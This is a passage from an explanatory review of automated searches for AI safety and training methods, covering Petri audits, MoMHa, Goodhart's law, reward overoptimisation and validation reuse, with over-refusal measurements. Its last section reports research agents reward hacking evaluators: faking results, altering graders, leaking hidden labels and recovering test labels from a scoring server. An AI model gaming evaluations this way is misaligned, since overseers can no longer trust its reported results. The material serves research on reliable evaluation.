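The winners passed the over-refusal gate but still failed to improve on the other benchmarks. In the main jailbreak run, the score combined HarmBench with two sets of attacks from JailbreakBench, and the leading method did improve on the held-out StrongREJECT benchmark.

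### Where the audit gains stopped

For two failures, the researchers ran Petri audits on methods from different parts of the leaderboard, with 100 audits for each method. Lower ratings are safer:

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the leaderboard (1st percentile) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

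Nearly all of the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the leaderboard. On prompt injection, the median method gained 6.2 points over the untrained model and the winner gained 6.6. On deception, the winner was no better than the median method, and the lowest-ranked method did worse than the untrained model, even though its benchmark score was above zero.

Chen and colleagues offer three explanations. Once a method satisfies the benchmarks, there may be nothing more to learn from them. Small models with half an hour of training may not be able to behave any better. Finally, the audit may improve by the same amount with each equal percentage increase in the score, in which case the gains look flat only because the top half of the leaderboard covers a smaller percentage increase. Prompt injection also has little room to improve, since a rating of 2.1 is close to the minimum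 of 1, but that can't explain the result for deception, where the winner still rated 5.7.

Four methods tested on two failures are too few to separate these explanations. The results do suggest that the last part of the search improved safety little outside the benchmarks. Methods from the middle of the leaderboard would be the better choice if they reduce instruction following less than the winners do.

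### Scoring ten failures at once

Chen and colleagues also ran larger searches that used Petri audits to score ten categories of harm together, in order to catch fixes for one failure that make another worse. Twelve agents worked for a week on GLM-4-32B, and another twelve on Qwen2.5-72B. The categories overlapped with the original failures but also included self-harm, child safety and *harmful uplift* (help that makes a user more able to cause harm).

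A plain geometric mean would often have been zero here, because the untrained models already did well on most dimensions and had little room to improve. The researchers replaced it with

score = (k / 10) × geometric mean of the gap closed on the k dimensions that improved.

If nine dimensions each close 30% of their gap and the tenth doesn't improve, the score is 0.9 × 30% = 27%. This fixes the problem with zeros but creates an incentive against small improvements. If the tenth dimension closes 1% of its gap, it enters the geometric mean, and the score falls to about 21%. The tenth dimension has to close more than about 10% of its gap for the score to exceed 27%.

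This quirk may have mattered in practice. The winner for GLM-4-32B scored 21.6%, and its weakest dimension was harmful uplift, where it closed 9.4% of the gap. It would still have scored 21.4% with no progress there. Harmful uplift was also the dimension that submissions most often made worse, in 135 of 340 cases. A separate gate rejected any significant worsening, but it took effect only twice.

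The ten dimensions did not conflict much with each other. About a third of submissions for GLM-4-32B and 62% of those for Qwen2.5-72B improved all ten. The conflict was with helpfulness. Of the 73 submissions that the gates rejected for GLM-4-32B, 69 refused too many harmless requests. The judge rated over-refusal from 1 (none) to 10 (refusing something plainly harmless), averaged over 548 conversations:

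| | Safety score (%) | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B, untrained | 0 | 1.011 |
| GLM-4-32B, best accepted | 21.6 | 1.047 |
| GLM-4-32B, highest rejected | 48.0 | 1.871 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, untrained | 0 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, best accepted | 38.7 | 1.015 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, highest rejected for over-refusal alone | 42.8 | 1.034 |

For GLM-4-32B, rejecting the higher score seems right. A model that flatly refused a harmless request in about one conversation in ten would get a rating of 1.871. For Qwen2.5-72B, the difference between the accepted and rejected models is equivalent to about one flat refusal in all 548 conversations. Many users would accept that difference in exchange for 4 points of safety.

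The over-refusal gate and the capability gate used nearly the same rule. Each rejected a model if its confidence interval was clearly worse than the untrained model's. The rule allowed a loss of 12 points on instruction following because 200 pass-or-fail items give a noisy result. It allowed almost no extra refusals because nearly every conversation got the same rating of 1, which makes the interval very narrow. The noise in each test therefore determined how much harm the gate accepted, when people should have set that limit.

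In the last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. The search again used Petri to score ten failures together, and it had gates for over-refusal, for signs that the model detected it was being tested, and for significant losses on any one failure. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best data set, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, with the full alignment training, closed 72%.

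This is a striking result for so little data, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The search chose its winner using the same kind of audit that produced the 65% figure, so Petri was no longer an independent test of that winner. Anthropic's full training also has to address many problems beyond the ten failures, and Chen and colleagues say the result does not apply to alignment overall.

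### MoMHa's joint reward

Mukherjee and Tanjim, of Adobe Research, left the model alone and searched the *harness*, the Python code around it. A harness writes the prompts, decides how many times to call the model, and extracts an answer from its replies. Their system, MoMHa, has a coding agent rewrite the harness and keeps a new version only if it raises

R = accuracy + safety − tokens / 100,000,

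where accuracy and safety run from 0 to 1 and tokens are the average number used per example. One point of safety is therefore worth one point of accuracy, or 1,000 tokens.

The search ranks harnesses by a weighted sum and keeps only the best one, although Mukherjee and Tanjim describe it as multi-objective. It can therefore miss candidates where the frontier curves inward, such as recipe B. It differs from an ordinary single-score search in that the agent reads all three measurements for every example, along with a log of each call to the model, so it can see which quality an edit changed.

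The search covered seven ability tasks, such as writing code and answering multiple-choice questions, and three safety tasks. Each task had 50 examples for the search and 50 for the final test. The search used Claude Haiku 4.5, and the researchers then tested the finished harnesses on 12 models.

The safety tasks come from U-SafeBench, which tests whether a model takes account of who is asking. Buying a bottle of tequila is an ordinary errand for most people but dangerous for someone who has said they have hepatitis. The score is

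safety = 0.5 × share of unsafe requests refused + 0.5 × share of harmless requests answered,

with half credit for partial responses. A model that refuses everything gets only 0.5.

On the ability tasks, "safety" seems to have meant passing automatic checks that rejected any harness using banned Python commands. Every version that passed had a safety score of 1. If that score was the safety term in the reward, it added the same amount to every candidate and could not affect their ranking. On the safety tasks, the main score already combined refusals and answers. MoMHa therefore probably never had to choose between a more accurate harness and one that behaved more safely on the same task.

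### Accuracy alone, two phases and scalar feedback

MoMHa's average safety score across the 12 models was 0.781. The main comparison, a similar search that optimised accuracy alone, scored 0.569. That system did not search for harnesses on the safety tasks and used a hand-written one instead, so the comparison can't support Mukherjee and Tanjim's claim that the extra objectives account for the whole 21-point difference. TextGrad, which improves only the harness's prompts, scored 0.747.

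The researchers also removed parts of MoMHa one at a time, which gives a fairer comparison because every version ran its own search:

| Version | Ability | Safety | Tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MoMHa | 0.539 | 0.781 | 572 |
| Two phases | 0.520 | 0.735 | 667 |
| Agent sees only the combined score | 0.539 | 0.754 | 640 |
| No token term | 0.512 | 0.748 | 641 |
| No safety instructions for the agent | 0.528 | 0.716 | 620 |

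The two-phase version first optimises accuracy and safety, then cuts tokens while keeping accuracy within 2 points. It did worse than the joint search on all three measures. Mukherjee and Tanjim attribute this to the first phase settling on a token-heavy design that the second can only trim. On fact-checking, the two-phase search kept a harness that always broke a claim into parts and then verified them, using about 1,483 tokens per example. The joint search found one that did this only for ambiguous claims and used between a third and a half as many tokens. Their explanation is plausible, and it is a good argument for including token use from the start. The second phase also had a very tight accuracy limit, since 2 points on 50 examples is one example.

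When the agent saw only the combined score, ability stayed the same and safety fell by 2.7 points. In a separate text-classification test, the best accuracy was 57% with full logs and 41% with scores alone. Adding written summaries to the scores lowered the best accuracy to 34.9%, perhaps because the summaries didn't show which call had gone wrong.

On one task, finding names of people, places and organisations in a text, accuracy was 69.1% without the token term and 56.2% with it. Mukherjee and Tanjim call this a deliberate trade of accuracy for cost and say it saves 800 to 1,600 tokens. The size of the loss is puzzling, because at the stated weight that saving would justify losing at most 1.6 points. Their appendix also gives another reward formula, which subtracts 10 points per 1,000 tokens instead of 1 and has no safety term. The search may have used that heavier weight, or the loss may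 have appeared only when the harness moved from Haiku to other models.

### How much the small tests can show

Each safety task had only 50 test examples. For one model, a score near 0.78 averaged over three such tasks has a standard error of about 3.4 points, which is more than the 2.7 points separating full MoMHa from the version given only combined scores. Averaging over 12 models reduces this error less than averaging over 12 independent sets of examples would, because all 12 models answered the same ones.

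The published error bars look much smaller, but the researchers calculated them by dividing the spread between the 12 models by the square root of 600, the number of models times the number of examples. Dividing by the square root of 12 would make them about seven times wider.

The results also vary a lot by task. Almost all of the advantage of full logs came from one safety task, on risks to physical health, where the version with full logs scored 75.5% and the scores-only version scored 66.7%. The scores-only version was slightly ahead on the other two tasks.

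The evidence on safety instructions is contradictory. In the comparison of versions, removing them lowered the physical-health result from 75.5% to 63.1%. In another experiment on the same task, the researchers emptied both the safety instructions and the file of task advice, and the combined score rose by 20%. When they replaced the Claude agent with Llama 3.3 70B, the combined score on the illegal-activity task rose from 0.530 to 0.953. Without several repeats of the whole search, it is hard to tell how much of this is chance and which part of MoMHa matters.

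### A test that resembles the reward

For its main comparison with ten other methods, Mukherjee and Tanjim used another combined score:

J = accuracy × safety / ln(tokens).

The published values are six times this, which doesn't affect the ranking. J has a different form from R, but it rewards the same three things. The other methods mostly optimised accuracy, so MoMHa had an advantage before the test began. MoMHa averaged 0.482 over the ten tasks, and the runner-up, TextGrad, averaged 0.422.

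The safety factor in J is a method's average score on the three safety tasks. It multiplies the method's result on each of the other tasks, which can reverse a comparison between two methods. At finding names in text, MoMHa was less accurate than the accuracy-only search (56.2% against 68.6%) and used more tokens (633 against 408), but its J was higher (0.491 against 0.427) because it had done better on unrelated questions about health and the law.

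The researchers disclose this feature, and they tried seven other ways to combine the measurements, one of which used a separate safety score for each task. MoMHa came first on the ten original tasks under all of them, and between first and third on seven public benchmarks, so the formula alone doesn't explain its lead. But all eight rankings rely on the same measurements, including safety ratings from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also the judge during the search. A second judge largely agreed, but it rated only 120 responses of the same kinds. MoMHa had no equivalent of Anthropic's Petri audits, which tested for the same failures in conversations unlike those in the benchmarks.

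### Scoring safety or gating on it

The two studies show how a search can go wrong both when safety is part of the score and when it is a pass/fail requirement. They don't show which approach is better, because neither team ran the same search both ways.

When MoMHa could check a rule exactly, such as a ban on certain commands, its gates let no violating harness through. The gates in Anthropic's study relied on samples, and they were too loose for instruction following and perhaps too strict for refusals.

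The two teams also handled over-refusal differently. Anthropic rejected any candidate that clearly increased refusals, however much it improved safety. MoMHa included over-refusal in the score, so a harness that refuses every unsafe request but answers only 56% of harmless ones gets 0.78, the same as one that handles 78% of each correctly. Someone choosing a harness would want to see the two rates separately. Mukherjee and Tanjim report that MoMHa beat simple step-by-step prompting on both, which is more informative than the combined score of 0.781.

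Anthropic's set-up would allow a direct test with modest compute, because each method trains for only half an hour. One group of agents could keep instruction following as a gate while another includes it in the score, with the same benchmarks and number of attempts for both. A large test of instruction following and a fresh set of audits would then show where each group's methods did worse.

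## Why the best-scoring candidate is usually worse than it looks

In Anthropic's audits for deception, the method at the top of the leaderboard did no better than one ranked in the middle. A search keeps whichever candidate scores best, and a candidate can score well because it was lucky or because the measure rewards the wrong thing. Trying more candidates gives the search more chances to find one that scores well for either of these reasons.

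### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

Economists and computer scientists call this problem Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical patterns tend to break down when people try to use them for control. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin.

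Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its link to the goal:

- *Regressional*: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing a high score also means choosing favourable noise. If a team tests 100 training recipes once each, the winner is probably both good and lucky.
- *Extremal*: the search reaches candidates unlike those on which people checked the proxy. A program that predicts binding strength may work well for molecules of ordinary size and badly for the very large ones that a search turns up.
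- *Causal*: the proxy and the goal usually go together, but changing the proxy does not change the goal. Informative answers tend to be long, so a model that has learned to grade answers may reward length, even though padding adds no information.
- *Adversarial*: someone with different aims knows the proxy and exploits it. If a leaderboard uses a public benchmark, for example, a developer can train a model on the benchmark's questions. The searching agent can do the same kind of thing, as the next section describes.

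These often occur together but need different remedies. Testing a candidate again on new items averages out noise, but a padded answer would get the same undeserved reward every time.

### How much of a winning score is luck

The regressional kind is simple to calculate. Write a candidate's score as M = G + ξ, where G is its true value and ξ is the error. Suppose G and ξ are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

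The true value and the error then have the same distribution and contribute to the score in the same way. For any score m, each therefore accounts for half of it on average, so E[G | M = m] = m/2. The search selects the winner using only scores, so the winner's expected true value is half its expected score.

The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51. Scores here have a variance of 2, so their standard deviation is 1.41. The best of 100 scores therefore averages 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55, while the winner's true value averages about half that, 1.77.

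If the variances differ, the expected true value is

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)).

The table gives the averages for the winner at two levels of noise:

| Candidates | Score, noise SD 1 | True value, noise SD 1 | Score, noise SD 0.5 | True value, noise SD 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.72 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.80 | 2.24 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.62 | 2.90 |
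| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 4.31 | 3.45 |

Searching more candidates still helps, because the winner's true value keeps rising. But its score rises faster. At the higher noise level, the gap between the two grows from 1.09 with 10 candidates to 2.72 with 10,000.

Reducing the noise in each score can improve the winner more than adding candidates does. Averaging four independent tests halves the standard deviation of the error. With 400 tests available, testing 400 candidates once each gives a winner with an average true value of 2.10, while testing 100 candidates four times each gives 2.24.

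Suppose the true accuracies of 100 recipes average 80%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Each recipe answers its own random set of 400 questions, which adds a standard error of about 2 points. The highest-scoring recipe will score about 87.1% on average, but its true accuracy will average about 83.5%, so its score would probably drop on a new set of questions.

People can also use the formula to correct the scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on AI agents that are part of the world they reason about, suggests that this makes regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat. If every candidate has the same amount of noise, the correction shrinks all the scores equally and the winner stays the same. The winner can change when some tests are noisier than others. A score of 3 with an error variance of 3 corrects to 0.75, but a score of 2 with an error variance of 1 corrects to 1, so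 the lower-scoring candidate is the better choice.

### When a few errors are very large

When errors are normally distributed, very large ones are so rare that a very high score almost always reflects some real quality. A score of 10 is far more likely to come from a true value of 5 and an error of 5 than from an error of 10 alone.

Other errors have *heavy tails*, which means that huge ones are uncommon but not vanishingly rare. Suppose that the probability density of an error of size x falls as 1/x³ when x is large, so that doubling the size makes an error eight times less likely. The likeliest explanation for a very high score is then an ordinary candidate with a huge error. If true values still follow the normal distribution, the expected true value at a high score m is roughly 3/m:

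| Score | Expected true value, normal errors | Expected true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.3 |
| 30 | 15 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

As the search tries more candidates, the winning score keeps rising, but the winner's true value falls back towards 0, the average for a candidate picked at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows more generally that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the distribution of true values, a higher score goes with a lower true value among the top scores.

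Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study the same problem in language models trained to maximise a learned reward. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model to try to limit the damage from errors in the reward. If the errors have light tails, relaxing the penalty lets the best model's true value rise without limit, but if they have heavy tails, some models can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original. The reward models they tested appeared to have light tails, but they warn that future sources of reward may not.

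In automated research, bugs can cause huge errors in scores. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to predict which of two chatbots would win a comparison, or whether they would tie. Its code stored the correct outcomes as text but configured the scoring function for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. As a result, the function returned a perfect loss of 0 for any predictions. A search that relied on this score would keep the candidate for good, and repeating the test would give 0 again. Investigating any score that looks too good before building on it is an easy way to guard against such bugs.

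### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the best-known measurements of what happens as optimisation against a learned proxy increases. Their proxies were *reward models*, networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of people, to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of these pairs.

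They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against these proxies in two ways. *Best-of-n* generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself to earn higher proxy scores. They used the gold model to measure how good the resulting answers really were.

To compare different amounts of optimisation, Gao and colleagues used d = √KL, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n, KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold scores followed these curves:

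- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

In each formula, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation lowers it. Both depend on the proxy's size and training data. The best-of-n curve is a parabola with its peak at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score would be 0.83 for the best of 10 answers, 1.00 for the best of 100, 0.95 for the best of 1,000 and 0.66 for the best of 60,000, while the proxy score would rise throughout.

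Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A penalty for moving away from the original model had only the same effect as stopping earlier, although the researchers suspect that this depends on the settings.

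Normally distributed noise can't explain why the curves turn down, because in the normal model above a higher score always means a higher expected true value, even if the gain is smaller than it looks. Heavy-tailed noise could produce a decline, but Gao and colleagues mainly attribute it to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Retraining the proxy on fresh labels along the way should therefore help. For reinforcement learning, their formula implies that splitting a run into k equal stages, with a new proxy for each, raises the final gold score by βd ln k if α and β stay the same and the distances covered in each stage add up.

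These results are from 2022, on models far weaker than today's. Later work has shown that the decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. With GPT-4 judging the answers, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

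The original experiments defined the gold model as the goal, so the curves leave out any difference between what people say they prefer and what they want, which matters in real projects. Gao and colleagues also warn that the curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy. The general shape of the curves is therefore more useful to an automated search than the exact formulas. If a learned judge ranks the candidates, people can check a few from each stage of the search against something closer to the real goal, and stop the search when those results start to fall.

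### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out how often proxies exist that are safe however hard a search optimises them. They compare *policies*, which are rules for choosing actions. A proxy is *hackable* if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true goal. Otherwise it is *unhackable*, and raising the proxy score can never make the true result worse.

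The main theorem concerns the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random. On this set, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true goal does, or if either the proxy or the goal rates all policies the same.

A simple version of the proof uses mixtures of policies. If a non-trivial proxy is unhackable, some policy is best on both the proxy and the goal, and some policy is worst on both. Rescale the two measures so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1. Suppose another policy gets 0.7 on the goal but 0.5 on the proxy. A mixture that tosses a weighted coin at the start, then follows the best policy with probability 0.6 and the worst otherwise, gets 0.6 on both. Switching from the other policy to this mixture raises the proxy score but lowers the goal score, so the proxy is hackable. An unhackable proxy must therefore give each policy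 the same rescaled score as the goal does.

The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. The result still holds when the choice is limited to policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic. It doesn't hold for a finite list of policies, where an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the goal always exists if at least two policies on the list behave differently.

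Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each. If the robot must make a definite choice to clean or not clean each room, a proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more.

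The two-room proxy also fails when random choices are allowed. If the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time, the proxy gives it 0.9 points, compared with 1 for cleaning only the attic, but the owner gets 1.9 points instead of 1.

A search that picks from a fixed list of recipes can therefore have an unhackable proxy in principle, but that proxy is hard to find, because checking a proxy against the goal requires knowing how the goal ranks the recipes. Training a language model is closer to the case the main theorem covers, because the model gives each possible answer some probability and training can adjust those probabilities by any amount.

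A hackable proxy may still be useful. Skalse and colleagues say their definition of hackability is arguably too strict, because it counts pairs of policies that no search would ever find. Under that definition, a dishwashing robot's proxy is hackable if some policy would solve climate change without washing a dish, but training the robot to wash dishes is very unlikely to produce that policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition clearly too restrictive and argues that a better one would distinguish reasonable proxies from unrelated measures and state how low the true reward must fall for the result to count as reward hacking.

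### What AIRA2 changed about evaluation

Several teams have used MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, to measure the gap between research agents' scores and their true performance. An agent earns a medal if its result would have won one in the original competition. It can test its candidates on validation data during the search, but the final result comes from a separate test set.

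Hambardzumyan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the researchers picked each agent's final submission by its test score instead of its validation score. This raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. The agents had therefore found better candidates than the ones they submitted. Real competitors couldn't select by test score. The gain also probably overstates what better selection could achieve, because test scores are partly luck too and the researchers picked the highest.

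AIRA2, a system from Meta, runs up to eight agents in parallel and combines the best of their programs. Its designers changed the evaluation in four ways:

1. They split the labelled data once, before the search, into 80% for training, 10% for scoring candidates during the search and 10% for choosing the final submission. Every candidate faces the same split.
2. The agents can't see the correct answers for the two smaller parts.
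3. A separate program scores every candidate, so agents no longer report their own results.
4. The final choice uses only the last 10%, which plays no part in the search.

These changes cost AIRA2 a fifth of its training data, but they paid off. On 30 competitions, the researchers measured *percentile rank*, which is 100 for first place on the human leaderboard and 0 for last. The table compares AIRA2 with a version in which agents split the data and scored themselves, both using Gemini 3.0 Pro:

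| Evaluation | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents score themselves | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| AIRA2's hidden, fixed evaluation | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute gains of 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72 hours to the new evaluation. These gains are slightly smaller than the differences in average score. Without the new evaluation, two more days of searching brought no improvement.

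The researchers also tried to find out why the older method does so badly. They conclude that evaluation noise, rather than overfitting, caused the decline that earlier studies had reported. In overfitting, the search gradually adapts its candidates to the peculiarities of the validation examples. If this were happening in AIRA2, choosing the final submission with the examples used during the search should work worse and worse as the search goes on. Instead, test results kept improving, and choosing with unseen examples made little difference. The researchers add that overfitting may still appear as agents get more compute.

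The calculation for the best of 100 candidates helps explain why a fixed split matters. When agents make their own splits, luck affects each candidate's score separately, but when all candidates are scored on the same examples, some of the luck is common to all of them and can't affect their ranking. If three-quarters of the error variance were shared in this way, the winner's average true value would rise from 1.77 to 2.24 without any extra tests.

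The comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed, because the version without the new evaluation combined inconsistent splits, self-reported scores and scoring bugs like the one that gave a perfect loss. The changes also didn't remove the gap entirely. Choosing by test score would still have raised AIRA2's percentile rank by about 4 points at 24 hours and slightly less at 72.

### Why reused validation data often does little damage

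Even when the evaluation is fixed and hidden, a search that tests hundreds of candidates on the same examples could in theory overfit to them. Yet on some benchmarks, most improvements have carried over to new test sets despite years of reuse. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) attributes this to the simplicity of successful strategies. A good training recipe is usually a short list of familiar choices, which leaves little room to encode details about particular validation examples.

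Their argument starts from a model that depends on the validation data only through a message. If the message must come from a list of K possibilities fixed in advance, at most K different models can result. The bound then takes three steps:

1. For one model chosen in advance and tested on n examples, the chance that its measured accuracy differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). This is Hoeffding's inequality.
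2. The chance that this happens for at least one of the K models is at most K times as large.
3. Setting that chance equal to δ and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln(2K/δ) / (2n)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, all K measurements are then within ε of their true values, including the one the search picks. The number of possible messages appears inside a logarithm, so even a very long list of them adds little to the error.

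Bertran and colleagues apply this to a search in which the only feedback is whether each new model beats the best so far. With up to 50 models, about 14 million sequences of feedback could lead to a seventh improvement. On 5,000 validation examples, with 95% confidence across all the improvements, the margin only about doubles, from 2.4 points for the first model, when there is one possible model, to 4.7 for the seventh improvement, when there are 14 million.

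The researchers tested the idea with Claude Opus agents on eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. An "explorer" agent used validation scores to improve a model over up to several hundred rounds. Another agent then summarised the explorer's strategy in at most 32 tokens, and a fresh "reproducer" agent tried to rebuild the model from only that summary and the training data. One 64-token summary for a simple image classifier gives the layer sizes, learning rate and batch size.

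Bertran and colleagues compared the models at each of the 41 points where the explorer had set a new record, and the reproducer matched the explorer at 38 of them. Without any summary, the reproducer only reached about the level of the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries carried information. However, the standard for a match was lenient because it allowed a relative difference of 5%. A reproducer with 89.6% accuracy would count as matching an explorer with 94%, despite making over 70% more errors.

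In another experiment, the explorer learned only whether each model had improved, not by how much. On all eight tasks, it did as well as or slightly better than the explorer that saw full scores, measured on data neither had seen. On the five classification tasks, a tighter version of the bound gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and scores on validation and unseen data actually differed by 0 to 1.9 points.

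The team also tested whether the method could detect overfitting by giving explorers direct access to the validation examples and telling them to maximise validation performance above all else. For some tasks they also used much smaller validation sets or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 records, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. Reproducers with 128-token summaries failed to match the explorer in every one of these 38 cases, but in only 6 of the other 64. Other teams could use this as an audit, looking more closely at any result that a fresh agent can't reproduce from a short description.

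The size of the validation set probably explains much of why these gaps are smaller than those on MLE-bench. At 94% accuracy, a score on 5,000 images has a standard error of about 0.34 points. Even if 100 candidates had independent errors, luck would add at most about 0.8 points to the winner's score on average. With 200 images, it could add 4.2 points. A tenth of a small Kaggle data set may contain only a few hundred examples.

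The theory guarantees less than the experiments suggest. The bound applies to the explorer's own models when the search gets only yes-or-no feedback, but in the summary experiment it applies only to the reproducer's model and is very loose. With 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 validation examples, the margin is about 20 points, because the calculation counts every possible string of tokens, including nonsense. The argument also fails if the language model's original training data included the validation data, since the information would not have to pass through the message. Bertran and colleagues found no sign of this but say that only newer data sets could settle the question.

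Both this study and AIRA2 concern the gap between scores on validation examples and scores on new examples of the same kind. A small gap doesn't show that the proxy was the right target, because a search with short training runs can still pick the fast starter described earlier.

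## When the searching agent exploits the evaluator

The agent that got a perfect score for predicting chatbot contests found a scoring bug by accident. An agent that can read the evaluation code, run commands and reason about how it will be graded can look for such bugs. If one candidate in 1,000 triggers a flaw, a blind search has only about a 10% chance of finding it in 100 tries, whereas an agent that reads the code might find it before its first experiment. Exploiting a bug found this way is the adversarial kind of Goodhart failure, even if the agent has no hostile aim and was only told to raise the score.

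Researchers call the result *reward hacking*, which means raising the score by exploiting the evaluator instead of doing the intended task. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, a study from Meta, sort the exploits of research agents into eight kinds:

| Kind | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Fabrication | Creates false or duplicated results |
| Altering the grader | Changes the evaluation code or something it depends on |
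| Label leakage | Uses held-out answers to train, select or predict |
| Omission | Leaves unfavourable results out of the reported total |
| Substitution | Swaps the required data, model or test for an easier one |
| Skipping the work | Submits a trivial or recycled result as new |
| Overfitting | Relies on known features of the test set |
| Exploiting the measurement | Produces what the scoring function counts, without the quality it stands for |

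The score alone can't show whether an agent exploited the evaluator, and sometimes the full record can't either. In a contest to train a small language model quickly, the evaluation group METR saw agents stop training as soon as they reached the target. METR needed the contest's human maintainer to distinguish brittle tricks like this from legitimate optimisation.

### The weak-to-strong study

The most detailed account of research agents exploiting an evaluator comes from a study that Anthropic published in April 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked agents to find ways of training a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems that are more capable than they are. The score was the *performance gap recovered*:

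PGR = (result − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher).

The ceiling is the strong model's result when it trains on correct answers. If the weak teacher were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 80%, a PGR of 0.5 would mean the strong model reached 70%.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing findings and code, and reached 0.97 for about $18,000. In the invented example, these PGRs correspond to 64.6% and 79.4%.

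The 0.97 is somewhat inflated because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned their test set into a validation set. The methods' results on two other tasks, judging whether mathematics solutions and computer programs are correct, are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter about twice the human result. The second-best method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on code.

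The researchers had tried to make the tasks hard to exploit. They removed the correct answers from the agents' working environment, scored submissions on a separate server and balanced the data so that a program's difficulty gave no clue to whether it was correct. The agents still found several exploits:

- They used regularities in the mathematics and coding data that pointed to the right answers without any help from the teacher.
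- They tested the programs directly instead of training a model to judge them.
- They tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one.
- They recovered some of the hidden test labels from the scoring server.

The researchers had predicted none of these exploits, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified the entries that relied on exploits. The team also used the chat task for the main search because it had been the hardest to exploit.

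Limiting the number of submissions helped little. Wen and colleagues report that a cap suppressed the exploits only when it was as low as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of searching. At any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and the same exploits appeared. This is probably partly because some exploits need very few submissions. An agent can find a regularity by studying the data, then confirm it with a single submission. A cap of ten would also severely hamper legitimate searches, which would get only one result every few dozen hours.

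Test data from a different source didn't catch the problem either, because a held-out measure detects an exploit only if the exploit fails on it. In the mathematics experiments, the training problems came from one collection and the test problems from another, but the regularities that the agents had exploited held in both.

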